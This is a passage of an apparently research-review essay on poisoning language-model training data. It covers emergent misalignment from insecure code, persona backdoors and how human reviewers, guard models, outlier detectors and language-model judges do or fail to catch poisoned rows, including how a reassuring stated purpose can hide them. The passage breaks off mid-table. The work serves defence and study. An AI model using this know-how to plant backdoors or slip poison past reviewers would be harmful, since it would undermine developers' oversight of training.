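The 2025 study included two comparison datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version was less harmful because the assistant was giving users what they had asked for, so its answers no longer implied bad intentions.

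A purpose written inside the examples can therefore change what a model learns as well as disguise the data. In the training sum given earlier, the two datasets had the same answers aᵢ and differed only in the user's messages uᵢ.

Because that sum leaves out the documentation, it matters whether a purpose is stated there or in the rows themselves. Suppose a provider describes a dataset as "vulnerable code for security teaching", but the requests in its rows are plain programming requests. The description gives the reviewer a good reason to accept the insecure code, while the model trains on the version that caused broad misalignment. Including the same explanation in each request would have prevented most of the damage. An honest firm could cause this by accident, for instance if it tidied the data by cutting users' messages down to the bare task.

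The protection is incomplete. In 2026 Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, retrained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning class preparation and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both sets of questions. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the teaching purpose had partly turned general misalignment into something like a backdoor triggered by the purpose itself.

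Other researchers have also found the teaching version to be a less reliable control than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that it is "a graded quantity, not a floor". The paper cites a study of open-weight models in which training on the teaching version made models significantly more misaligned, though less so than the plain insecure code did. In the paper's own experiments, misalignment rates didn't distinguish the two versions.

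Some developers now add such explanations deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they attach an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, hoping the model won't generalise that behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that this suppresses misalignment on standard tests. But instructions that resembled the original could bring the misbehaviour back, including some with the opposite meaning, so what the models learned from the instructions didn't always match what the words meant.

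Mixing bad data with good data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the questions came with an instruction to format answers like code, 22.3% were misaligned. The helpful conversation is a real cover task, and a customer who tested the model on conversation would have found little wrong with it.

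Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects, and about how common this is. One account, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that models already contain a general representation of bad behaviour, and that using it is an easier way to fit the data than learning a special rule about code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each explanation rests on a different mix of data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. The effect is also less widespread than the early results suggested. One attempt to reproduce it, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, with the effect concentrated in the largest.

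### Harmless facts that add up

A specialist could object to insecure code, but would find nothing to object to in the narrow sets of harmless facts that Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues used to train models in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). One dataset combined 90 personal questions, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary instructions and maths problems. The 90 questions also shared an unusual formatting instruction.

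The trained model behaved normally until a question included that formatting, and then it often took on the persona. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the formatting was present, and 11% of their answers to general questions were misaligned. A reviewer who read 100 rows at random would see about three answers that fit the persona, such as liking Wagner, which many people do. None of these answers is wrong, so human label disagreement would be close to zero.

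*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a second example, in which a model was trained only to match numbers with cities. The answers included names such as "Danzig", the German name for what is now Gdańsk in Poland. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to express German nationalism and bring up Germany's imperial and Nazi past unprompted.

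It is hard to know how often this happens by accident. Liu and colleagues cite later work that found such generalisation brittle, often failing to appear when the setting changes. Unlike the rows of a number list, the rows in these datasets have something in common that a reviewer could recognise. Someone who knew the history might read a few dozen of the city names together and wonder why they were all in German.

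## What human reviewers notice in poisoned data

People who inspect poisoned pictures catch most wrong labels but often miss changes to the pictures themselves. Programmers who read poisoned code data easily find crude insertions but hardly ever notice subtle changes. The participants in these experiments knew they were looking for something wrong, and none of the researchers varied the data's stated purpose. The results therefore show how well people spot poison, but they don't test premise 1 of the argument above, that reviewers use the stated purpose to decide what would look wrong. The closest evidence on that premise comes from radiology and from searches for rare objects.

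### Professional labellers

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest of these experiments. They made 16 sets of 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They poisoned 100 photographs in each set, using a different method for each set. The poisoned photographs were in the same positions in every set, so the choice of photographs didn't affect the comparison.

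The team recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each set to three reviewers. No reviewer saw more than one set, so they couldn't learn from one attack what to expect in the next. They judged whether each picture was clean and matched its label.

Across 16 poisoning methods, professional reviewers caught 91.67% of the poisoned pictures from the one method that changed only labels, about 89% from the ten that changed both labels and pictures, and less than 14% from the five that changed only pictures. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. Flagging pictures at random at that rate would catch about 9% of the poisoned ones, so the reviewers did only slightly better than chance on picture-only changes.

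Suppose a developer deletes every picture the reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the same for every kind of attack. The poisoned share then falls from 10% to about 1% when only the labels are wrong. When only the pictures have changed, it falls to about 9.5%, and the developer also deletes about 80 clean pictures.

The 92% figure rests on one attack and three reviewers. The other two figures are more reliable because they come from more reviewers, thirty for the mixed attacks and fifteen for the picture-only ones. The pictures were tiny, however, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that resolution and subject matter could affect how well people do. The instructions may also have widened the gap, because reviewers had to check whether the label fitted the picture, which is the normal task at labelling companies, but had no comparable question to answer about the picture itself.

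Many defences need a small set of examples known to be clean, so even 1% poison left in that set can matter. When Zeng and colleagues put one poisoned image into a trusted set of 100, the share of poison one detector caught fell from 99.95% to 3.11%. Their automated method for choosing clean examples splits the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. It selected entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks.

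### Programmers reading code data

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, could find poisoned examples in code. They explained data poisoning to the engineers but didn't describe the attacks. The engineers then searched three samples of 375 examples. Each sample came from a training set in which 5% of the examples were poisoned.

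In one sample, every poisoned example contained the same useless piece of code, and all three engineers found all of them. In another, the useless code varied, and the engineers found 88.89% of the poisoned examples on average. In the third, the attack changed only variable names. One engineer found none of these examples, and the three found 4.45% on average.

The engineers put the most time into the renamed variables, averaging 126 minutes, compared with 44 on the repeated code and 67 on the varied code. The published percentages are consistent with two engineers flagging 20 and 23 examples, with one correct flag each. About one example in twenty was poisoned, so picking at random would have worked about as well.

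In an interview afterwards, one engineer said he was skimming the sample with the repeated code when he noticed something he had seen before, so he used his editor's search function to find the other copies. The repetition exposed the attack, though each copy might have passed on its own. With the renamed variables, he found no pattern to search for and ended up flagging messy code. Reviewers who have been told that poison is present but can't see it may flag whatever looks untidy.

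*SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed this method with three graduate students, who looked for poison in written programming requests. The students caught 100% of the requests in which a nonsense word appeared three times, 85.71% of those in which it appeared once, and 3.17% of those in which the trigger looked like ordinary emphasis.

There are several reasons not to rely on that last figure. The students saw versions of the same request made by all three attacks, so they may have learned from the nonsense words to expect poison to look like nonsense. Jin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Their illustration of the test shows only the requests, so the students may not have seen the answers. The answers in the poisoned rows contained reversed comparisons, such as "less than" where the task needed "greater than", which a careful programmer might well have caught.

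Both studies had only three participants, too few to estimate how programmers in general would do. But the contrast between crude and subtle changes is so large in both that it probably isn't due to who happened to take part.

### Ability to tell and readiness to flag

A reviewer can pass a poisoned row because it looks the same as a clean one, or because it looks slightly odd but not odd enough to report. Psychologists separate these using signal detection theory. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, define sensitivity as how separable the targets are from everything else, and criterion as the threshold at which an observer decides that a target is present. The usual formulas are:

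d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer flags poisoned and clean rows equally often. The reviewer leans towards passing rows when c is positive and towards flagging them when c is negative.

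Nguyen and Tran (2021) report both rates in *WaNet*, which allows the calculation. They took 25 pictures of traffic signs, made an altered copy of each and asked 40 people to say which of the 50 were genuine. The participants had first learned how the attack worked. They repeated the test with several attacks, including one that put a visible patch on the sign and a new one that slightly bent the whole picture.

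The table gives d′ for this experiment and for the one with professional labellers. The values are rough because they use averages over many reviewers, and the labellers' values assume the same false-alarm rate throughout.

| What the attack changed | Study | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Zeng and colleagues | 91.7% | 9.1% | 2.7 |
| Label and picture | Zeng and colleagues | 89.2% | 9.1% | 2.6 |
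| Picture only | Zeng and colleagues | under 14% | 9.1% | under 0.3 |
| Visible patch on the picture | Nguyen and Tran | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Slight bending of the picture | Nguyen and Tran | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

People could often tell the bent pictures from genuine ones (d′ of 1.2), although Nguyen and Tran call the bent ones undetectable by humans. Nguyen and Tran base this on people missing 38.6% of the bent pictures, which they consider not far from the 50% that random choices would give. But these people flagged only 17.4% of the genuine pictures, and someone who flagged 17.4% of everything at random would have missed 82.6% of the bent ones. Some people noticed, for example, that a round sign wasn't quite round. The conditions were favourable because half the pictures were bent and the genuine version of each sign was somewhere in the same set.

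The same people could have caught far less with the same ability. Their criterion was 0.3, a mild lean towards passing pictures. If they had flagged only 2% of genuine pictures, a d′ of 1.2 would have given a detection rate of about 20%. A reviewer whose employer complains about every needless flag might end up with a similar rate.

Making people pick one picture as poisoned removes the effect of any caution about flagging pictures. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five, using 200 groups from each of three datasets. The participants had heard what triggers typically look like, but they chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing.

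Here sensitivity was essentially zero, so telling reviewers to flag more pictures would make them flag more clean and altered ones in the same proportion. Reviewers might have done better if they had known this attack, as Nguyen and Tran's participants knew theirs. The two experiments also used different alterations, so comparing them doesn't show how much the training helped.

A stated purpose could plausibly affect either a reviewer's sensitivity or their criterion. For example, with the billing dataset that also teaches a model to recommend one company's products, a reviewer busy checking the answers about bills may not notice that the same company keeps coming up, which lowers sensitivity. Another may notice the company but assume it is the client, which raises the criterion. An instruction to report anything odd, however innocent it seems, could help the second reviewer. The first hasn't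 noticed anything odd and would need a reason to look at the recommendations.

### Reviewers who aren't expecting poison

The participants in these experiments had generally just been briefed on backdoors, and the professional labellers at least knew that some pictures might not be clean. Most people who check datasets at work have had no recent briefing, so they would probably catch less of the poisoned data.

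On the other hand, the researchers had reasons to show that people miss things. Yang, Jin, Xiang and Nguyen, each with co-authors, tested reviewers on attacks they had designed themselves and wanted to show were hard to see. Zeng and colleagues were arguing for an automated tool. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the subtle attacks are difficult cases, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well people do on an average poisoned dataset.

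No participant received a misleading description of the data's purpose. A direct test of premise 1 would give two groups the same rows with different descriptions and compare their detection and false-alarm rates. Without such a test, the support for the premise in human reviewers comes from analogies with other kinds of inspection.

The best-known analogy is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe added a picture of a gorilla to a CT scan and asked radiologists to search that scan and others for signs of lung cancer. Most of the radiologists didn't notice the gorilla.

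A radiologist who ignores a gorilla in a scan has arguably done the job properly, because the gorilla has no medical meaning. A dataset reviewer's job, however, usually includes noticing anything that shouldn't be there. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five papers on the subject in radiology, notes that some of them used unexpected findings that did matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. Those findings are more comparable to the payload in a poisoned dataset. The review also describes how noticing one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice others. A data reviewer who finds and fixes a few broken rows might similarly become less alert to other problems.

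Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, a task closer to reading a dataset than examining scans is. One report contained something unexpected. For some physicians this was an examination finding in the wrong place, and for others it was a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. The researchers compared how often physicians noticed each. With little change, the same design could test whether a dataset's stated purpose affects what reviewers notice, by keeping the unexpected row fixed and varying the description that comes with the file.

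Even a strong result from such a test would need careful interpretation. Inattentional blindness experiments rely on giving people a demanding task, whereas a dataset description is only a few sentences. The description might direct a reviewer's attention as strongly as an instruction to look for tumours does, or the reviewer might forget it after ten rows.

### Searching for something rare

Poison is also scarcer in practice than in these experiments. In the tests that mixed poisoned and clean data, 5% to 50% of the items were poisoned, while 250 poisoned rows in a million is 0.025%. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

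Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 by varying how often the target appeared in a search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect seems to be even stronger for very rare objects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-security game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference.

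Caruso and colleagues explain that earlier research attributes these misses mainly to the criterion, meaning how much evidence people demand before reporting a target. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. Some misses may just be hasty responses, since people can catch such mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer.

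Whether dataset reviewers miss even more than the poisoning experiments suggest depends on the feedback they get. In many of the search experiments, people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When nearly every trial has no target, this feedback keeps confirming that "nothing there" is correct. In some more recent experiments without feedback, people did not become more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. In certain sorting tasks, where people judged items one at a time, they did the opposite and stretched a category to include more borderline cases as it became rarer.

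Reviewers who read a dataset row by row and rarely find out whether a row they passed was poisoned are much like the people without feedback. The rarity of poisoned rows might therefore do less harm than rarity does in baggage screening, or it might lead reviewers to flag more clean rows. It could still hurt a team whose members are repeatedly told that their flags were wrong.

The search research also offers a possible remedy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which people missed fewer targets when they were given extra trials with known targets and told afterwards how they had done. But when people were looking for two different targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If the same holds for data, planting known bad rows in a review would mainly help reviewers find similar rows, and would help less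 with a payload that nobody had thought to plant.

### What a sample review can catch

These recognition rates matter more when a reviewer reads only part of a dataset. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, ten of them poisoned, and the reviewer reads 100 rows chosen at random. About 35% of the time, the sample contains no poisoned rows, so even a perfect reviewer would pass the dataset. If the reviewer recognises only 15% of the poisoned rows they see, roughly the professional labellers' rate for picture-only changes, they will miss the poisoning about 86% of the time.

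The general formula, which is a close approximation, is:

chance of missing ≈ (1 − s × r)ᵏ

Here s is the share of rows the reviewer reads, r is the share of poisoned rows the reviewer recognises when reading them, and k is the number of poisoned rows. In the example, s is 0.1, r is 0.15 and k is 10. The formula treats each poisoned row as a separate chance to notice the poisoning.

| Recognition rate (r) | Chance of missing after reading 100 rows | Chance of missing after reading all 1,000 |
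|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 15% | 86% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 39% | practically 0% |

A stated purpose can't change which rows are in a random sample, so in this example it affects only how often reviewers recognize the poisoned rows they see. If a reassuring description cut that rate from 50% to 15%, the chance of missing the poison would rise from 60% to 86%. No experiment has measured these two recognition rates for a real description, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

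The formula also overestimates how well the reviewer does, because it counts any flag on a poisoned row as a success. At the labellers' false-alarm rate, someone who reads 100 rows would flag about nine clean ones, while the sample contains only one poisoned row on average. Whoever sorts through those flags will probably be working from the same description.

The assumption that each row is a separate chance is even more doubtful. Poisoned rows in one dataset usually resemble each other, and a reader who finds an innocent explanation for one will probably apply it to the rest. In the extreme case, 15% of reviewers recognise every poisoned row they read and the other 85% recognise none. The average recognition rate is still 15%, and a review of 100 rows misses the poison about 90% of the time, not much more often than before. But reading the whole dataset no longer helps much, because the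 chance of missing the poison is still 85%, compared with 20% in the table.

A misleading purpose would tend to push a review towards this extreme case, because the reader applies one description to every row. But similarity can also help the reviewer. Once one of the engineers who searched for repeated code had recognised a single copy, he could find the others in minutes.

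## What automated screens measure in a dataset

A program can check every row of a dataset, so it avoids the sampling problem that limits human reviewers. Some programs score how well a text is written, some look for harmful content, and others look for rows that differ from the rest. None of them measures intent. Most also don't receive the dataset's stated purpose, so they can't check rows against it.

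### Quality filters

Developers built quality filters to remove junk from web pages, and Graf and colleagues point out that nobody designed such filters to detect hostile insertions. Every filter in the pipeline they tested accepted or rejected each page as a whole, so a comment planted under an article would be kept or removed along with it.

A classifier's standard of quality comes from the examples used to train it. Some developers hand-pick a set of good texts, then train a classifier to estimate how likely a new text is to belong to that set. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier whose good examples were mostly questions with answers. The classifier misjudged some news articles as low quality, apparently because of their format.

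Other developers ask a large language model to grade a sample of pages, then train a smaller, cheaper model to copy the grades. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French language models, collected grades for 500,000 pages based on accuracy, grammar and usefulness. The smaller model reproduced these grades moderately well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of about 75%.

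In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much such grades depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, and ran both versions through three filters that score educational value from 0 to 5. Average scores rose on all three filters, from 1.19 to 1.49 on the least affected. Between 5% and just over 7% of pages, depending on the filter, failed originally but passed after rewriting.

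Some of that rise may be deserved, since a clearer page is easier to learn from, and the rewriting may have accidentally changed some of the content. But the original grades also seem too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to grade 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot, using the same criteria as the language model. The human scores were 0.77 points lower on average.

Cleaning web text can still remove crude poison. Some developers have a model rewrite pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed planted gibberish and other unnatural text. But about two-thirds of the planted claims favouring one company over another survived. Those claims were ordinary sentences on ordinary subjects, which these pipelines are designed to keep.

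### Content moderation and guard models

Content moderation programs estimate how likely a text is to be harmful in a specific way, such as encouraging violence. Guard models are language models trained to do a similar job on conversations with AI systems. Both are better at detecting harm that is visible in the words than harm in records of AI agents, which often lies in an action that would be normal in another context.

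In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran four guard models on records of agents browsing websites and using customer-service tools. In the poisoned records, the agent sent private information to an outside server. Some of these records came from agents misled by a compromised web page or tool, and the researchers altered others directly. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

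| Guard model | Web, compromised page | Tools, compromised tool | Web, altered records | Tools, altered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

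AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the records from compromised pages with no false alarms, which is a good result. Those records contained the instructions that had misled the agent, which probably made them easier to detect. The directly altered web records contained no such instructions, and AprielGuard caught only 3.2% of them. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the records from the compromised tool also contained such instructions and AprielGuard caught under 10% of those.

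GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the harmless tool records. Boisvert and colleagues traced this to customers' addresses and card numbers, which are normal in conversations about retail orders. The model in effect filtered for personal data. Its detection rate was lower than its false-alarm rate because a detection counted only if the model flagged the correct step in the record.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that the guards fail because they examine inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending a customer's details to a server could be routine or theft, depending on what the user asked for and what happened earlier. Even the best result would have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned web records in the dataset. The researchers' other experiments suggest this is enough to have some effect on the trained agent.

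### When every row is acceptable

A row-by-row screen scores each row and flags it if the score is too high. A row's score doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset. Suppose the billing dataset contains 200 requests for advice, and 180 of the answers recommend the same company. An honest dataset might recommend that company in 20 of its 200 answers. If the screen passes those 20, it will also pass 180 answers like them in the poisoned dataset. A screen strict enough to flag the 180 would also flag the 20 honest answers.

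*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that checks that judge examples one at a time have a basic limit, because data can teach harmful behaviour even when every example is acceptable.

A rule about a whole file can still depend on judging rows one at a time. Davies and colleagues quote a policy under which OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejects a dataset with "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". A row counts toward that total only if it breaks the rules on its own. The forum customer whose file failed after nearly all its rows had passed the public moderation tool may simply have faced a stricter test of single rows.

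If someone thought to count company names in the billing dataset's answers to requests for advice, the count would reveal the difference between 20 recommendations of a company and 180. It wouldn't explain the difference, because the company might be one the attacker favours or the client that ordered the data.

### Comparing word counts

The simplest dataset-level screen compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in some reference data:

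ratio = count in suspect data ÷ count in reference data

One kind of screen divides a word's frequency in the suspect data by its frequency in a reference set. If a strange word appears 50 times in the suspect data and once in a reference set of the same size, its ratio is 50. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such a screen on a standard backdoor dataset before turning to their own attack. The dataset's trigger was an odd inserted word, and the screen flagged every poisoned row and no clean ones.

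The screen did equally well on the dataset of harmless facts matching Hitler's biography, with a clean version of the data as the reference. But it flagged none of the poisoned rows in the same research's dataset about Israeli dishes. The payload in that dataset evidently didn't depend on words unusual enough to stand out.

If a screen uses general conversation as its reference, "invoices" and "refunds" would appear far too often in an honest billing dataset. Using a clean version of the same dataset as the reference avoids this problem, but a firm that had one could just train on it.

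Comparing many words produces false alarms by chance. If a screen tests 20,000 words and each harmless word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking suspicious, it will flag about 20 harmless words. Someone then has to decide which flagged words matter, and will probably rely mainly on the dataset's stated purpose.

### Outliers inside a model

Other dataset-level screens look for rows that produce unusual activity inside a trained model. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record its activations in the last layer before the output for each training example. They then group the examples by label and split each group into two clusters based on how similar the activations are.

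A network can reach the same answer for different reasons. If poisoned data has taught it to read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit, it gives that sign the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but it is responding to the sticker in one case and the speed limit in the other, so the activations differ. In tests, poisoned examples almost always ended up in a separate cluster from clean ones. Examples with a clean label tended to split into clusters of roughly equal size, so an unusually small cluster could indicate poisoning.

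Chen and colleagues also brought people back into the process by displaying the pictures in a suspicious cluster together. A reviewer could then see at once that a group labelled "speed limit" consisted of stop signs with stickers. The display shows the reviewer the kind of repeated pattern that one of the engineers reading code had to find by luck.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example an outlier score instead:

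τᵢ = [(R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v]²

Here R(xᵢ) is the network's internal representation of example i, R̄ is the average representation for its label, and v is the direction in which that label's representations vary most. An example far from the average in that direction gets a high score. The method removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. In tests on small photographs, it removed many of the poisoned pictures, often all of them, and largely eliminated the backdoor. The same calculation on the raw pictures didn't work, because the difference between poisoned and clean pictures was clear only in the network's learned representations.

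Tran and colleagues prove that the scores can separate poisoned examples from clean ones if the two groups are far enough apart:

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The left side is the squared distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. On the right, σ is a limit on the spread within each group and ε is the poisoned share. The required distance between the averages grows as the poisoned share shrinks, from about 11σ at 5% poison to about 155σ at 0.025%. The method can still work when the distance is smaller, but the guarantee no longer applies. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that spectral signatures were ineffective on code models at extremely low poisoning rates.

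Some related methods can locate an inserted trigger by hiding one piece of a row at a time and checking whether the model's prediction changes sharply. There is less to find when the task itself is the trigger, as in PoisonForge.

### Poisoned code without a trigger

Outlier methods depend on poisoned rows having something in common that clean rows lack. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested them on data with no trigger, in which the poisoned rows paired normal programming requests with working code that had a security flaw. Each training set had 1,200 rows, up to a fifth of them poisoned, and Improta used three fairly small code models.

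Spectral signatures did poorly even under favourable conditions. With a fifth of the rows poisoned, the method caught 25% of the poisoned rows in its best result, and half of the rows it flagged were clean. It had flagged about a tenth of the dataset, so picking the same number of rows at random would have caught about 10% of the poison. On the weakest model, it caught only 2%. It also flagged about a tenth of the rows when the data contained no poison, because it always removes the top-ranked rows.

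Activation clustering was less stable. On entirely clean data, it wrongly flagged 1% to 61% of the rows, depending on the model and settings. Both methods did worst on the model that was worst at writing code, so they might work better on larger models with better internal representations.

Semgrep, a simpler tool that searches code for known patterns of insecure programming, did better than either. When poisoned rows made up 5% of the data, it caught 58% of them, with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. When they made up 20%, it caught 62%, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. At 5% poison, it correctly flagged 35 rows and wrongly flagged 80. Improta recommends this kind of scanner as a first check, partly because it is quick and doesn't require training a model.

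Looking across a dataset isn't always better than looking at single rows. The flaw was visible in the code, and Semgrep, which reads each row alone, had rules for many such flaws. It still couldn't distinguish a deliberate flaw from a careless one. In a dataset described as "vulnerable code for security teaching", it would flag many of the rows, and a reviewer could attribute every flag to the dataset's stated purpose.

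### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads rows and uses written instructions to decide which to remove. It can respond to the meaning of a row, and a defender can add information about a new attack to its instructions without retraining. Draganov and colleagues tested one judge without information about the attack and another with it.

The judge without this knowledge first read 1,000 rows and listed suspicious themes, then removed rows that matched them. It caught every poisoned row in the standard backdoor dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. The researchers explain that the falsely flagged rows showed bad behaviour despite lacking the trigger, so removing them may have been sensible. But the judge also flagged 7.8% of rows in the researchers' own clean dataset, which would mean a lot of needless review in a large dataset.

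A judge given a description of what to look for did even better. It caught all the poisoned rows in the Hitler dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, and all those in the Israeli dishes dataset, which the word counts had missed. It succeeded on the Hitler dataset because someone had told it what the harmless-looking rows implied together.

Draganov and colleagues also reconstructed two datasets of the kind Davies and colleagues had studied, in which ordinary-looking answers carried coded information. They used harmless quiz questions and gave the judge a full explanation of the code. The judge removed all 1,035 coded rows from each dataset and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that a judge can accurately apply detailed knowledge of an attack. Defenders rarely have such knowledge, so the result provides little evidence of how often a judge would discover a code by itself.

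*Phantom Transfer* found that data that appeared designed to teach concise answers still passed on a hidden preference after every data-level screen the researchers tried. As with subliminal learning, describing the attack to a judge helps little if the rows contain nothing it can recognise. The researchers thought the rows looked harmless but didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

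### Screening during training

A screen that removes whole rows makes one decision about everything in a row. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found this to be a weakness in two guard models, which blocked far fewer harmful examples when the harmful content was inside a harmless task. They proposed DR-SFT, a training method that judges each token separately. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes defences that reduce the effect of suspicious data during training, as DR-SFT does, from those that remove the data beforehand and those that examine and repair the model afterwards.

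The method compares two reference models. One has normal safety training, while the researchers have deliberately broken the safety training of the other. The two tend to agree about harmless text, but the broken model gives much higher probabilities to the words of a harmful answer. DR-SFT uses this difference to reduce how much the new model learns from each token. With the settings in the main experiments, the weight given to a token is approximately:

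weight ≈ the smaller of 1 and 2p/(p + n)

Each token's weight in training depends on how likely a safe model and a broken model are to produce it. If both give the token a probability of 10%, the weight is 1 and the token has its normal influence. If the safe model gives it 1% and the broken one 19%, the weight is 0.1, so the token has about a tenth of its normal influence. The harmless tokens in the same row can still teach the model its intended task.

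The results varied widely between models and tasks. When An and colleagues hid harmful content in maths data, Llama-2 complied with 42.2% of harmful requests after ordinary training. DR-SFT cut this to 1.3%, but also lowered the model's maths test score by 2.5 points. With the same data, it cut Gemma 3's compliance from 91.5% to 42.0%. When the harmless task was summarising conversations, Gemma 3's rate fell only from 90.0% to 75.4%.

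An and colleagues acknowledge that DR-SFT depends on which kinds of harm the broken model has learned. If the two reference models give similar probabilities to a harmful token, its weight stays close to 1 and the new model learns it normally. DR-SFT would therefore probably do little about the billing dataset that keeps recommending one company, because breaking a model's safety training shouldn't make it more likely to recommend that company.

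## How a description changes the verdict of an AI reviewer

Some AI reviewers can read a dataset's documentation as well as its rows, so a reassuring stated purpose could affect their verdicts. Researchers tested something similar with language models that check code for security flaws. Context around the code changed the verdicts of every model they tested, and one model went from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing.

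We can only infer that these results apply to datasets, because no published experiment appears to have given AI reviewers the same dataset with different stated purposes. The closest studies left the purpose out. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave an AI auditor the data, its file name and the trained model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) had AI auditors predict side effects from the dataset's rows.

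The comparison with code is still reasonable. A proposed code change usually comes with a description by the person who wrote it, and the reviewer has to decide whether the code does anything the description leaves out. But a dataset's payload can be spread over many rows, so its reviewer has less to weigh against the description and could be more influenced by it.

### The same code under different framings

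A framing effect occurs when a different description changes a reviewer's verdict on the same item. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 247 files of real code with a known vulnerability and 250 in which developers had fixed one. They asked six language models about each file using five versions of the question, for a total of 14,910 queries. One version was neutral, and the other four described the code as vulnerable or safe, either weakly or firmly.

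The table compares the neutral question with the firm statement that the code was safe. Each pair of percentages gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. The last column gives d′, the measure of sensitivity used earlier for human reviewers, first for the neutral question and then for the firm statement.

| Model | Neutral question | Told the code was safe | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
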